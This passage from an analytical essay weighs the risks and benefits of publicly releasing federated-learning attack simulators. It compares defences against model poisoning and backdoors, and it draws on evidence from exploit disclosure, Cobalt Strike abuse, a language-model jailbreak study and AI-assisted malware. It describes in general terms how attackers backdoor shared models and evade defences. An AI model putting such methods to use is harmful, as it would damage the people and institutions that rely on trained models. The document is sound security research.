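| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | Failed to run | 47.9% | Failed to run |
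| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Six of the 17 defences, including Krum, m-Krum and the trimmed mean, did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning on MNIST. Someone who had read only FedSecurity's results might have used m-Krum against this kind of attack. But m-Krum was one of the best defences against backdoors, especially on CIFAR10.

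FLTrust has the best figures in three of the four columns, but it requires the server to hold a small set of clean data. Dao and colleagues rule this out because it conflicts with the promise that data stay with the clients. That objection is strong for a phone keyboard but weaker for hospitals, where the coordinating institution may have its own patient records. Most other defences did poorly when clients' data differed. In that setting, average accuracy under model poisoning was about 80% with FLTrust and about 66% with the next best defences.

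The BackFed tests add to the doubts about well-known rules. The trimmed mean, the geometric median and FoolsGold all made a gradual fixed-trigger backdoor more successful than plain averaging did. On CIFAR10, the success rates were 82.6%, 81.0% and 86.5%, compared with 58.2% for plain averaging. However, after the attack on CIFAR10 stopped, the backdoor kept working on more than half of the triggered images for only 20 to 70 rounds under these three rules, compared with 263 under plain averaging. On handwritten characters, the three rules did not make the backdoor fade sooner.

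Defences meant to identify malicious updates performed very differently on different data. The next table shows, for some of these defences, the share of fixed-trigger updates they caught and the share of honest updates they wrongly flagged when there was no attack.

| Detector | Caught, CIFAR10 | Caught, handwritten characters | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-Krum, told the true number of attackers | 83.0% | 26.3% | 0% |
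| DeepSight | 10.4% | 93.7% | 25.6% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 69.4% | 39.3% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 21.4% | 5% |

m-Krum was the best of these on photographs and nearly the worst on characters, while DeepSight went from worst to best. Its zero in the last column means little, because Dao and colleagues told it that there were no attackers to remove.

They also measured how much accuracy the robust rules lose when every client is honest. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 74.8%, clipping 73.3%, Krum 68.2% and the median 54.1%. Small gaps may be due to chance, since the m-Krum detector reached only 72.5%, even though with no attackers to remove it should average every update, just as plain averaging does. But chance cannot explain the 27.9% accuracy, with no attack, of robust learning rate, a defence that reverses parts of an update when clients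 disagree about the direction. On CIFAR10 it was the only robust rule that reduced the success of the IBA backdoor at all, from 100% to 60.8%.

Public simulators have shown that many published defences are weak or reduce accuracy too much. Knowing which defences to avoid is a benefit, although it doesn't stop an attack. Operators can't choose a defence from a ranking, because the ranking changes with the data, the model and the attack. They have to run tests on data similar to their own, and few hospitals could build the software to do that. This is the best reason to release the simulator as well as the results.

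### A defence that came out of FedSecurity

Han and colleagues concluded from their tests that a defence should stay inactive until there are signs of an attack, and should then remove malicious models without harming honest ones. They report that these findings led them to develop a new defence, which *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes. The defence is now called CustodianFL, and the paper appeared at a workshop of the 2026 NDSS security conference.

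CustodianFL works in two stages. In each round, the server compares the direction of every client's model with the directions of the previous shared model and that client's earlier model. If every similarity meets a threshold, the server averages the models as usual. Otherwise, it starts the second stage, in which it measures each model's distance from the previous shared model and calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances. It then removes every model whose distance exceeds $\mu + \lambda\sigma$, where the operator chooses $\lambda$.

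If the distances follow a normal distribution, the chance that the second stage removes a particular honest client is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda^2/2}$$

For $\lambda=3$, the usual choice under the three-sigma rule, this is about 0.15%. The server also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that lets clients check that it ran the defence correctly without seeing each other's models. The proof makes it harder for a dishonest server to skip the defence, but it doesn't stop the server from reconstructing data, because the server still receives every model.

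The design directly addresses the loss of accuracy seen in FedSecurity's tests. But its second stage can fail in small groups, because an extreme value raises the mean and standard deviation that set the cut-off. Suppose nine of ten clients are at distance 1 and the attacker is at distance 100. Then $\mu$ is 10.9 and $\sigma$ is 31.3, so with $\lambda=3$ the server removes only models beyond 104.8 and keeps the attacker's. Moving the attacker to 1,000 raises the cut-off to about 1,049. In general, no value among $n$ can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.85 for ten clients. With $\lambda=3$, the rule cannot remove any model unless there are at least 11 clients.

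If the operator lowers $\lambda$ to 2, the cut-off in the example is about 73.5 and the server removes the attacker, but the limit on each honest client's chance of wrongful removal per run of the second stage rises to 2.7%. In a group of four, $\lambda$ would have to be below 1.5 to remove an attacker, and that limit would then be above 8%. CustodianFL therefore suits large federations better than the small business groups that Han and colleagues had in mind when they chose ten clients for FedSecurity's tests.

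Independent evidence would help settle how well CustodianFL works. Han and colleagues report that models trained with it perform about as well as models trained without an attack. They also compare it with 12 earlier defences, and only CustodianFL meets all eight of their criteria, but they chose those criteria themselves. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dao and colleagues include CustodianFL in their published tests.

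The CustodianFL paper is weak evidence for releasing FedSecurity, because six of the seven people who wrote it also worked on FedSecurity. They could have run the same experiments and designed the same defence without putting the package online. Showing that the release helped would require a better defence from people who had the software only because it was public.

Neither of the larger comparisons presents a new defence, though both give advice on design. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining outlier detection with robust statistics, and Dao and colleagues want future work to concentrate on backdoors with optimised triggers. Dao and colleagues also describe an older public package, Backdoors101, as popular among researchers who develop attacks and defences. That supports the idea that outsiders build on released code, but they use it to build attacks as well as defences.

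### What platforms offer

Even an excellent defence protects only the systems that use it. In March 2026 Chen and colleagues listed the protections offered by 14 federated learning platforms and found no defence against poisoning on 11 of them. The exceptions were IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and the open-source platform Flower.

| Platforms | Used for | Listed defences against poisoning |
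|---|---|---|
| FATE, MindSpore Federated, PySyft, FedLearner | Real deployments | None |
| PaddleFL, FedML | Simulation and deployment | None, although FedML includes FedSecurity |
| TensorFlow Federated, FLUTE, FedScale, FedLab, PFLlib | Simulation | None |
| IBM Federated Learning | Real deployments | Krum |
| FederatedScope | Simulation and deployment | Bulyan, Krum and others |
| Flower | Simulation | Bulyan, Krum |

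After the correction for FedML, four of the 14 platforms offer such defences, including three of the eight that support real deployments. A platform can offer a defence that nobody switches on, so these numbers are closer to an upper limit on adoption than an estimate of it.

All 14 platforms list at least one privacy technique, such as adding noise to updates or encrypting them. Developers have therefore built difficult protections when these support privacy, the main selling point of federated learning. Lack of technical skill is thus unlikely to be the main reason that defences against dishonest participants are missing. Customers may ask for privacy more often than for these defences.

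Chen and colleagues attribute low adoption of defences to complicated software, heavy computation and the need for extra infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues found that the defence DeepSight took about 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging, partly because it runs the model on up to 20,000 random inputs, while simple rules such as Krum and the median took 15 to 53 times as long. Even the slowdown from simple rules may matter little in practice, since in Dao and colleagues' tests Krum took 0.44 seconds per round and plain averaging took 0.35. Heavy computation therefore explains why operators avoid the most elaborate defences, but not why so many platforms lack simple ones.

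Operators may also have decided that the defences are not worthwhile. Most never see an attack, and the median defence lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points in a test without an attack. Chen and colleagues advise operators against installing heavy defences just because researchers rank them highly. They recommend tests that reflect the operator's own clients, and monitoring for sudden instability or loss of accuracy. An operator who follows this advice could benefit from a simulator without ever installing a defence from it.

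In a post on its discussion forum, Flower proposed building standard versions of common attacks, including backdoors and label flipping, into its platform, along with a systematic way to evaluate defences. Flower asks users for designs, code and priorities, so the proposal is at an early stage. If Flower carries it out, users would have the tests inside software they already run, which removes one obstacle to adoption. Attackers would have the same access, and a separate package such as FedSecurity would then add less for either side.

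In Google's newer system for its Android keyboard, phones no longer compute updates, which removes a whole type of attack without any robust aggregation rule. Google did not need a public simulator to make this change.

The break-even calculation counts only adoption caused by the release. Krum dates from 2017, six years before FedSecurity, so three platforms may have adopted it without the influence of any simulator. The strongest case of adoption caused by FedSecurity is FedML itself, whose users received FedSecurity's defences along with its attacks.

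### Would defenders fall behind without publication?

Another argument for release does not depend on any particular defence. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, present an open-source framework for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. They accept that criminals could use it, but argue that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. In their view, systems would become less secure, and whoever had the tools would gain power.

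In their own experiment, they ran 25 scripted conversations with each of nine language models, trying to get instructions for crimes such as insurance fraud. They judged the answers themselves and counted 19 of the 225 attempts as successful. When they let another language model adapt each message to the target's previous reply, 108 of 225 succeeded. A developer who tested only with fixed scripts would have badly underestimated the danger, but the same improvement would give a criminal more than five times as many successes.

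The argument that defenders gain is strongest where attackers can build good tools themselves and many defenders cannot. This is plausibly the case for simple poisoning attacks. Anyone able to alter a client can flip the sign of an update, while a small hospital network may have nobody who could build a federated system to test the consequences. Taking every simulator offline would therefore hinder the hospital network more than the attacker.

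The argument by Lempinen and colleagues is weaker for difficult attacks. They offer no evidence that malicious actors would keep improving their tools if researchers stopped publishing, and some attackers depend on published research. They also assume that defenders have no access to unpublished tools, although large companies can build their own and researchers can share software privately. Finally, their argument is about ending all publication. Researchers could withhold one new attack and still publish the established ones, with little risk that security research would stagnate.

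Language models are also easier to access than federated learning systems. Any attacker or tester with an account can try a scripted conversation on a commercial chatbot, but access to federated training requires a place among the clients or control of the server. This makes an attack tool less useful to outsiders in federated learning, but it also weakens the argument that attackers are already testing these systems every day.

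### Rehearsal and secrecy

Publishing defences lets attackers test their attacks against them. Fang, an attack in FLPoison, relies on such testing. In the version aimed at Krum, the attacker runs a copy of Krum and adjusts the malicious model until the copy would select it. Fang dates from 2020 and its inventors needed only a description of Krum, so withholding FedSecurity three years later would not have prevented this kind of testing. However, the adjustments are slow. Zhang and colleagues found that Fang took 97 times as long as normal training, which could make a client miss the server's deadline.

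Practising against the wrong defence gains an attacker little. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR10 tests, models' average accuracy across all the defences was 50.5% under the Fang attack, 50.3% under random noise, which takes no rehearsal, and 71.2% without an attack. Rehearsal therefore helps most when the attacker knows which rule the server uses. BackFed's results for Krum partly support this. On CIFAR10, an attack in which all the malicious clients send greatly enlarged updates in a single round worked far better against Krum than a gradual attack. The enlarged updates lie so close to one another that Krum tends to pick one of them. On handwritten characters, however, Krum stopped both attacks, so knowing the rule would not have helped an attacker choose between them.

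Supporters of publication reply that a defence is weak if it works only while it is secret. Cryptographers have followed this principle since the nineteenth century by assuming that the enemy knows how a cipher works and keeping only the key secret. Han and colleagues make a similar assumption for CustodianFL, whose attackers can observe the defence and adapt to it.

The reply works well for defences that limit how much any one client can change the model. If the server clips every update to a size of 1, an attacker who knows the limit can still send an update of size 1 in the wrong direction, but the server will shrink anything larger to 1. An operator can therefore publish such a defence at little risk, and outsiders may find mistakes in it.

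It works less well for defences that recognise attackers by their behaviour. FoolsGold relies on an attacker's clients resembling each other, so an attacker who has read about it has a reason to make them differ. CustodianFL is an intermediate case, because an attacker who knows its thresholds can stay just inside them and still do some damage, but the thresholds limit the damage in each round. Most of these defences have nothing like a key that the operator can change after a leak.

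Secrecy can still slow less skilled attackers, even if it would not stop an expert. Without a public copy of the defence, they have to experiment on the live system, where each attempt requires taking part in a training round and may alert the operator. A package like FedSecurity lets them experiment on their own computers instead.

Attackers can learn from a released package which defences exist, but not which one a particular hospital network uses or how strict its thresholds are. The operator can keep those choices private and change them from time to time, while still testing them as if attackers knew them. Operators who keep the published sample settings lose this advantage, because attackers would naturally rehearse against those settings first.

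## What happened when attack tools for ordinary software were released

The record of what attackers do with published attack material is much longer for ordinary software than for federated learning. This material includes disclosures, which describe a flaw in a program; exploits, which are code that takes advantage of the flaw; and offensive security tools, which are larger packages that testers use to imitate an intruder on a network whose owner has agreed to the test. FedSecurity looks like an offensive security tool because it is a ready-made package with adjustable settings. But each of its attacks is more like an exploit, because it takes advantage of one particular weakness.

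### Attacks before and after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with honeypots, which are computers set up only to attract attackers. They searched records from 14 honeypots, covering nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws. They found attempts on only 44.

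They then compared the change in attacks on flaws that were public but unpatched with the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret. They calculated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per day, but that figure contains a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on public flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but they recorded this in their results table as a rise of 1.96. Recalculating from the table's averages gives an effect of about 0.27, less than the standard error of 0.33 they reported for the original figure. The correction also removes the benefit they reported from patching an already public flaw.

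Arora and colleagues' regressions don't use that table, and in one of them publication has a smaller effect, about 0.11 attacks a day. The estimates for patching a public flaw are too unstable to rely on, since one model gives 0.17 more attacks a day after the patch and another gives about 31 fewer. They also tested whether available exploit code affected attacks and found no significant effect. But their model already had a separate term for nearly every attacked flaw, so it could hardly have detected an effect.

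In the study by Arora and colleagues, the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, compared with 16 days when a patch was released with it. They infer that attackers use patches to find the flaw and expect many users to install them late.

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham also studied timing, in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They compared flaws disclosed fully to the public with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread them to more targets and raised the risk of a first attack, but it did not change the total number of attacks. Ransbotham and Mitra explain in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016) that the attacks also end sooner. The effect of full disclosure was greater when defenders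 had many other new flaws to deal with.

If simulators had the same effect, $g$, the rise in attempts in the break-even model, would be close to zero over the long run. Releasing them could still do harm, because more of the attacks would come before operators had adopted a defence.

An older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, described in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were disclosed. These attacks had gone on for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Some attackers therefore already had the capability, as supporters of publication say, but far more attacks followed once everyone could read about the flaws.

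### Published exploit code

Attackers who cannot write their own code should gain more from released code than from a description of an attack. *Prioritization to Prediction v7*, a 2021 report by the security company Kenna Security and the research firm Cyentia Institute, compared exploited flaws that had public exploit code with those that did not. The flaws with code were about a third of the total, but they accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, at six times as many organisations. According to the Cyentia Institute's summary, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average when the code came out before the patch. The institute concludes that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders.

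These differences are large, but publication may not have caused all of them. Researchers probably write more exploits for widely used software, which attackers would prefer anyway. Published code also helps security companies recognise an attack, so it may reveal attacks that were already happening. Kenna Security itself raised this second possibility in *Responsible Exposure?*, its announcement of an earlier report in the series. That report had found that attackers had a 47-day advantage when exploits came before patches.

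Errors in the records can create a false link between the release of attack code and attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, collected dates for 3,758 exploited flaws from public sources. In their first attempt, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when an exploit was published, because one data collector had recorded publication as exploitation. With such data, attacks would seem to begin the day the code came out, even if there had been none. After correcting this, the researchers still found 1,041 dates that fell on days when a catalogue had listed or imported a backlog. Those are the dates of catalogue updates, and the attacks may have begun years earlier.

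*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, November 2026) avoids some of these problems by following both exploit code and attacks after a sudden rise in disclosures. In April, Anthropic had given a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could search their own code. The study compared these companies with 26 other large firms outside China, before and after the launch. The companies with access disclosed many more flaws, and the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. But attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws these companies disclosed each month within three months, both before and after the launch.

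A standard scoring system gave the extra flaws about the same probability of exploitation as earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws they expect to bring the best return. If so, more exploit code gives them more choice but doesn't lead to more attacks. The estimates are imprecise and cover only the first months. They rule out a doubling of attacks on these companies, but not a moderate rise or fall.

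It is also uncertain whether the same limit would apply to federated learning. A criminal gang with thousands of flaws to choose from may have no time for another one, but a disgruntled administrator who wants to damage one particular hospital network has fewer options, and a single suitable program could make the attack possible.

Attackers often exploit flaws that have no public exploit code. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) lists 215 flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of the year, of which 66 (31%) had public exploits. For the other 149, attackers presumably wrote the code themselves or got it from each other. Criminals have traded exploits for money for years, as *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) documents. Together with the Kenna figures, this suggests that skilled attackers can start without public code,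 and that publishing code mainly lets more people carry out attacks.

Defenders can use the same code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that turns public exploits into rules for detecting attacks. Writing these rules by hand is slow. For 33 of the flaws in the study, the first rule appeared a median of 22 days after the exploit code became public.

### Testers' tools in attackers' hands

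An exploit loses value as users install the patch, but an offensive security tool can remain useful for years because it helps an intruder who is already inside a network. Security professionals disagree about publishing these tools for much the same reasons that researchers disagree about simulators, though those in favor also value the tools for training new researchers.

In 2020 Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer complained in *The OST map* that little research supported either side. He compiled a list of 129 open-source offensive tools and searched malware samples and security reports for signs of their use. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), the users ranged from low-level malware gangs to elite financial criminals and state-sponsored groups. Intezer's *Turning Open Source Against Malware* (2020) reports that mentions of such tools in thousands of reports had risen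 steadily since 2015.

This is good evidence that attackers adopt released tools, even when they could write their own, but weaker evidence that the releases caused more attacks. Security companies may have become better at recognising the tools, and a state-sponsored group that used a free tool might otherwise have attacked the same victim with a private one. Litvak's survey covers only what attackers used, so it cannot measure the marginal risk of releasing a tool.

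Reusing public code can also make attackers' tools easier to detect. Litvak showed how to write detection signatures based on code from open-source tools, because code is harder to disguise than the text in a program. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that Intezer searched for one open-source library and found many almost undetected tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. This search would not have worked if the group had written that component itself.

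More recent data come from companies that scan the internet for command-and-control servers, which intruders use to direct the machines they have hacked. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that in 2020, two testing tools, Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, accounted for about a quarter of the more than 10,000 such servers that the security company Recorded Future had found. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) states that most of the 20 most common offensive tools are now at least partly open source. The company believes most of the tools it tracks have both legitimate and malicious users, so some of the servers it counts may belong to authorised testers.

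Criminals also routinely use public tools. One group, Storm-1175, used the same small set to steal passwords, run commands on other machines and copy data out, and then deployed ransomware. Recorded Future linked that set of tools to ten different flaws. Patching any one flaw would have closed one way in but left the tools just as useful.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is commercial software for professional security testers. A tester uses it to place a program called an agent on a computer inside the client's network, then controls the agent from a server, as a real intruder would. When it came out in 2012, its maker saw that criminals might want it. According to Recorded Future, the company vetted buyers and charged high fees, but it also offered a trial version for immediate download. Criminals cracked the trial and sold unauthorised copies on underground markets. The source code later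 leaked.

In 2021, attackers with a cracked copy of the tool hijacked more than 80% of the computer system of Ireland's Health Service Executive and forced the organisation of over 100,000 people offline. According to Microsoft, criminals used cracked copies over two years to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

In 2023, Microsoft began working to remove illegal copies of Cobalt Strike with Fortra, which owns the tool, and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats. That March they obtained a US court order, relying partly on copyright claims, as Microsoft explains in *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*. The partners seized more than 200 domains. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they also cut the time between finding an unauthorised server and shutting it down to less than one week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.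 In June 2024, police forces working through Europol identified 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use and took down 593 of them in 27 countries, according to Security Affairs' *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors*.

Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, said that the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% in two years (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*). Fortra has an interest in a good result, and other companies' figures are less consistent. Spamhaus, which tracks criminal servers, recorded a 41% fall in misuse in its *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024). The police operation began on 24 June, when that period was nearly over, so the earlier legal campaign is a likelier cause. But in the second half of 2025 Cobalt Strike was still at the top of the Spamhaus list, and Recorded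 Future's detections fell only slightly that year.

The big fall came in 2026. These are the counts from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026), which covers January to June:

| Command-and-control servers | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 3,451 | 1,110 | −68% |
| Sliver | 1,904 | 3,008 | +58% |
| Havoc | 515 | 357 | −31% |
| DeimosC2 | Outside the top 20 | 102 | – |
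| All types of malware | 21,425 | 14,952 | −30% |

Sliver, a free, open-source testing tool, has replaced Cobalt Strike as the tool with the most servers. Fortra had told ITPro that some attackers would move to less popular tools. Spamhaus leaves open whether the crackdown or a change in attackers' preferences explains Cobalt Strike's fall.

Switching between tools seems to explain at most part of the fall in Cobalt Strike servers. Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers and Sliver gained 1,104, so even if every new Sliver server belonged to a former Cobalt Strike user, switching to Sliver would account for less than half of the loss. The combined count for the testing tools in the top 20 fell by about 22%, from 5,870 to 4,577. That is less than the 30% fall for all malware, so these tools now make up a larger share of a smaller total. Fewer servers doesn't necessarily mean fewer victims, because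 one server can control many machines.

Vetting the users of a simulator may not keep it from attackers. Cobalt Strike's buyers were vetted, but criminals still got the software because they needed only one version that was easy to download. The company's ownership of the software did later give it grounds for legal action. An open-source licence lets anyone copy the software, so there are no illegal copies to remove. Copyright claims therefore cannot easily stop attackers who switch from Cobalt Strike to the open-source Sliver, and the same would be true of attackers who use FedSecurity.

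Cobalt Strike was also easy to track, because its users have to run servers that scanners can find. Someone who rehearses a poisoning attack in a simulator on their own computer runs no such server, so there could be no count like Spamhaus's of people who use simulators this way.

### AI in attacks

Attackers can use AI as a tool itself or to help them use existing tools. Recorded Future found that AI-enabled attacks became more visible in the first half of 2026 but mostly supplemented established methods. One example is PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that sends descriptions of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns instructions that help the program stay installed. Gemini is an ordinary commercial model that nobody had released as an attack tool.

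Attacks that needed less human help soon followed. Recorded Future cites a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets, as proof that AI agents can find a weakness, confirm it, build an attack and carry it out with little human help.

Even so, Recorded Future argues that only a small proportion of newly found flaws are likely to become a threat, because attackers still need targets they can reach and a return that justifies the effort. Its count of exploited flaws did rise by 34%, from 161 in the first half of 2025 to 215 in the first half of 2026. But it is unclear from the count alone how much of this increase AI caused, since better detection or more known flaws would also raise it.

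### Why an attack on federated learning might leave no record

Researchers can study attacks on ordinary software because so many people watch for them. Companies assign each flaw a public number, catalogues list the flaws that attackers have used, and honeypots record attempts automatically. Still, the records depend on who is watching. Mosk found that the first evidence of exploitation appeared a median of 175 days after publication for flaws in Chinese firms' products, compared with the day of publication for those of the US companies with early access to Mythos. About 0.6% of the Chinese firms' flaws had recorded attacks within 90 days and 1.6% eventually did, so a count that stopped at 90 days would have missed most of the flaws with recorded attacks.

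Attacks on federated learning would be harder to detect. A poisoned model may look like one that trained badly, and backdoors and data reconstruction leave even fewer signs. Honeypots would help little because, as Arora and colleagues point out, they do not capture attacks aimed at a particular organisation or carried out by its own employees. Those are the most likely attacks on a small group of hospitals or banks. A hospital that discovered an attack might also prefer not to publicise it.

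So a lack of public cases would be weak evidence of how many attacks had happened. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of being discovered and made public. After 20 attacks, the chance that none has become public is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If each attack had a 50% chance instead, the chance that none had become public would be less than one in a million. Han and colleagues may be right that real attacks are infrequent, but a lack of public cases would support them only if someone had been well placed to detect the attacks.

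Even if an attack were discovered, investigators might not be able to tell whether the attacker had used a simulator. Intezer could identify open-source tools because malware contains pieces of their code, but a poisoned update contains only numbers. Investigators might recognise the method from the pattern in those numbers, but several packages include the same methods, and the attacker could have programmed the method from a paper. To confirm that a simulator was used, someone would probably have to find the package on the attacker's computer.

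This makes it hard for critics or supporters of release to use incidents as evidence, because misuse of a particular simulator can be shown only if such traces survive, and a lack of traces does not prove that nobody misused it.

### How far the analogy holds

Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that lessons from software flaws apply to AI, and the comparison with federated learning depends on what an attack costs and what it can earn. Arora and colleagues set out a simple model of this decision. Suppose an attacker can attempt $\kappa$ attacks, a share $q$ of the targets are vulnerable, each success is worth $\rho$, and each attempt costs $c$. Getting working attack code costs a fixed amount, $C_0$. The attack pays when

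$$\kappa(\rho q - c) > C_0$$

Releasing code reduces $C_0$, perhaps to almost nothing. What this changes depends on the other quantities, which are very different in the two fields.

An exploit for ordinary software can work on every unpatched copy in the world. Suppose an attacker can try 100,000 computers, 1% of them are vulnerable, and each success is worth $5. Each attempt then earns $0.05 on average and costs $0.01, so the expected gain is $4,000. If writing the exploit would cost $10,000, the attacker won't write it. Once somebody publishes it, the attack becomes profitable for this attacker and for every other attacker in the same situation.

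Attackers usually have to attack each federated learning system separately, so $\kappa$ may be 1. Suppose an attack is certain to work, getting access to a client costs $40,000, and writing the code costs $10,000. An attacker who expects to gain more than $50,000 will attack even if no code is released, and one who expects less than $40,000 won't attack even if it is. Free code changes the decision only for attackers who expect between $40,000 and $50,000. If an AI agent can write the code for $1,000, that range shrinks to between $40,000 and $41,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why free code matters less when access is the main expense.

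A dishonest server operator pays nothing for access, so $c$ is close to zero and the price of the code may determine whether they attack. A curious administrator who would never spend $10,000 to look at patients' records might run a free program. In this respect, data reconstruction is more like ordinary hacking than poisoning is, although the reconstruction attacks in FedSecurity would probably recover little from a modern system.

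Attacks can do considerable harm even when there are few targets. One successful backdoor in a phone keyboard's shared model could reach every phone that receives the model, with no further work by the attacker.

**Ease of reuse.** Criminals can use Cobalt Strike for the same job as testers, on the same kinds of computers. A dishonest client would have to adapt FedSecurity's poisoning code, much like an exploit written for a different version of a program. But the history of offensive tools gives little reason to expect this difficulty to last. Litvak found open-source code embedded in other people's malware, so attackers are willing to take components from a package and adapt them.

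Criminals who break into ordinary networks have well-tested ways to make money, above all ransomware. Making a shared model less accurate is harder to profit from. A backdoor in a bank's fraud detection could be valuable, but the attacker would still have to commit the fraud and collect the money. Medical records reconstructed from model updates could also be valuable if they were accurate enough to use. The gangs responsible for much of the abuse of Cobalt Strike therefore have little reason to turn to poisoning while easier methods still make money. Governments, competitors and angry employees care less about immediate profit, so the history of attack tools for ordinary software is a poorer guide to what they would do.

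Users of ordinary software may take a long time to install a patch. Kenna Security found that organisations took about 900 days to reach a given stage of repair for Linux and SAP software, but about 22 days for Google and Microsoft products. A federated learning operator can protect the whole system at once by changing the aggregation rule, but the protection is rarely complete.

Many attacks on federated learning are therefore like exploits published before their patches, the case in which the Cyentia Institute found that publication harms defenders. But the harm it measured was mainly lost time, since attacks came 98 days earlier. When FedSecurity was released in 2023, most of its methods had been public for two to four years, so defenders had already lost that time. A package with working code for a new attack, released before anyone had a defence against it, would be much closer to the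 case the Cyentia Institute studied.

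## Ways to release a simulator with less risk

FedSecurity's developers published a paper, working code, sample settings and instructions. They could have published less. Shevlane and Dafoe list what an AI researcher can choose to make public, from basic results up to code, trained models and easy-to-use tools, and they note that each item helps different people. For an attack simulator, the main choices are these:

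| What the developer publishes | Misuse it still hinders | Defenders it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A paper that describes the attack in words | Running, rehearsing or comparing the attack without programming it first | Operators with no programmers, and researchers who want to check the results |
| The paper with pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps for human readers | The same, but less strongly | Mostly operators with no programmers |
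| Code that works only in simulation | Running the attack on someone else's training | Operators who need to test the deployed system itself |
| Components that can join live training | Very little, since only access remains as an obstacle | Nobody |

Withholding a simulator's code tends to stop defenders as well as attackers of the same skill. For example, a small hospital network and its disgruntled administrator are about equally able to turn a paper into a program, so publishing only the paper hinders both. Coding agents have made this work easier for both, especially when the paper includes pseudocode, which is close to the instructions an agent works from. Shevlane and Dafoe add that publishing a paper without tools often prompts other people to build them.

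Limiting the code to simulation prevents direct use of the package on a live system, but it doesn't stop attackers from rehearsing attacks in the simulator. The limit doesn't affect most researchers, since they compare attacks and defences in simulation anyway. It does hinder operators with questions about their own deployment, such as whether a defence still works when devices are slow or short of storage. There are few such operators, and a developer could deal with them individually.

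### Drawing the line in code

FedML's software is at the most permissive end of this range because users can run its attacks on real devices, according to the *Overview* of its security package. FedML's *Attacks* page gives an example in which four clients, one of them malicious, train a digit classifier. The same settings file specifies the attack and cross-silo training over a network. Users with several machines run the client program on each.

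The arrangement inside the program is similar. *FedMLSecurity* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the FedSecurity paper, gives pseudocode for one round of training. In it, the server's ordinary aggregation routine checks whether an attack is switched on before combining the models, and the client's ordinary training routine makes a similar check before training.

An operator who installs FedML for real work may therefore also install a setting that can poison the trained model. Someone with control of the server's settings could use it without programming, but could also ruin the model in many other ways. A client gains even less, because model poisoning runs at the server and only data poisoning would work from a client's machine. A client who wants to train on false labels can already change the labels directly. Accidents may be the more realistic worry, since an engineer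 who copies the sample settings into a real project could leave the attack on.

A developer could separate simulation from deployment in several ways:

- Put the attacks in a separate package that the deployment version does not contain.
- Make the program refuse to start an attack when the settings specify a real network.
- Allow attacks on a real network only if every participant's own settings permit a test.

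The last option would still allow experiments like the one on the Theta Network, where the operator had agreed to take part. All of the options would prevent accidents and stop people who cannot program, but they would not stop a programmer, who can delete a check from open-source code in minutes. Separating the attack code should take little work for FedML, because its attack functions already have their own folder. It should be even easier for Flower, whose developers are still asking users how to organise the attacks they may add.

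Making a simulator more realistic is likely to remove some of the protection against misuse that its artificial design provided. FedSecurity's model poisoning needs the server's view of every client, which makes its results less realistic but also means that a dishonest client cannot use the code as it stands. In TFLlib, malicious clients see only one another's updates, which makes it a better test of a defence but also brings the code closer to what a real attacker could run.

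### A defence with every attack

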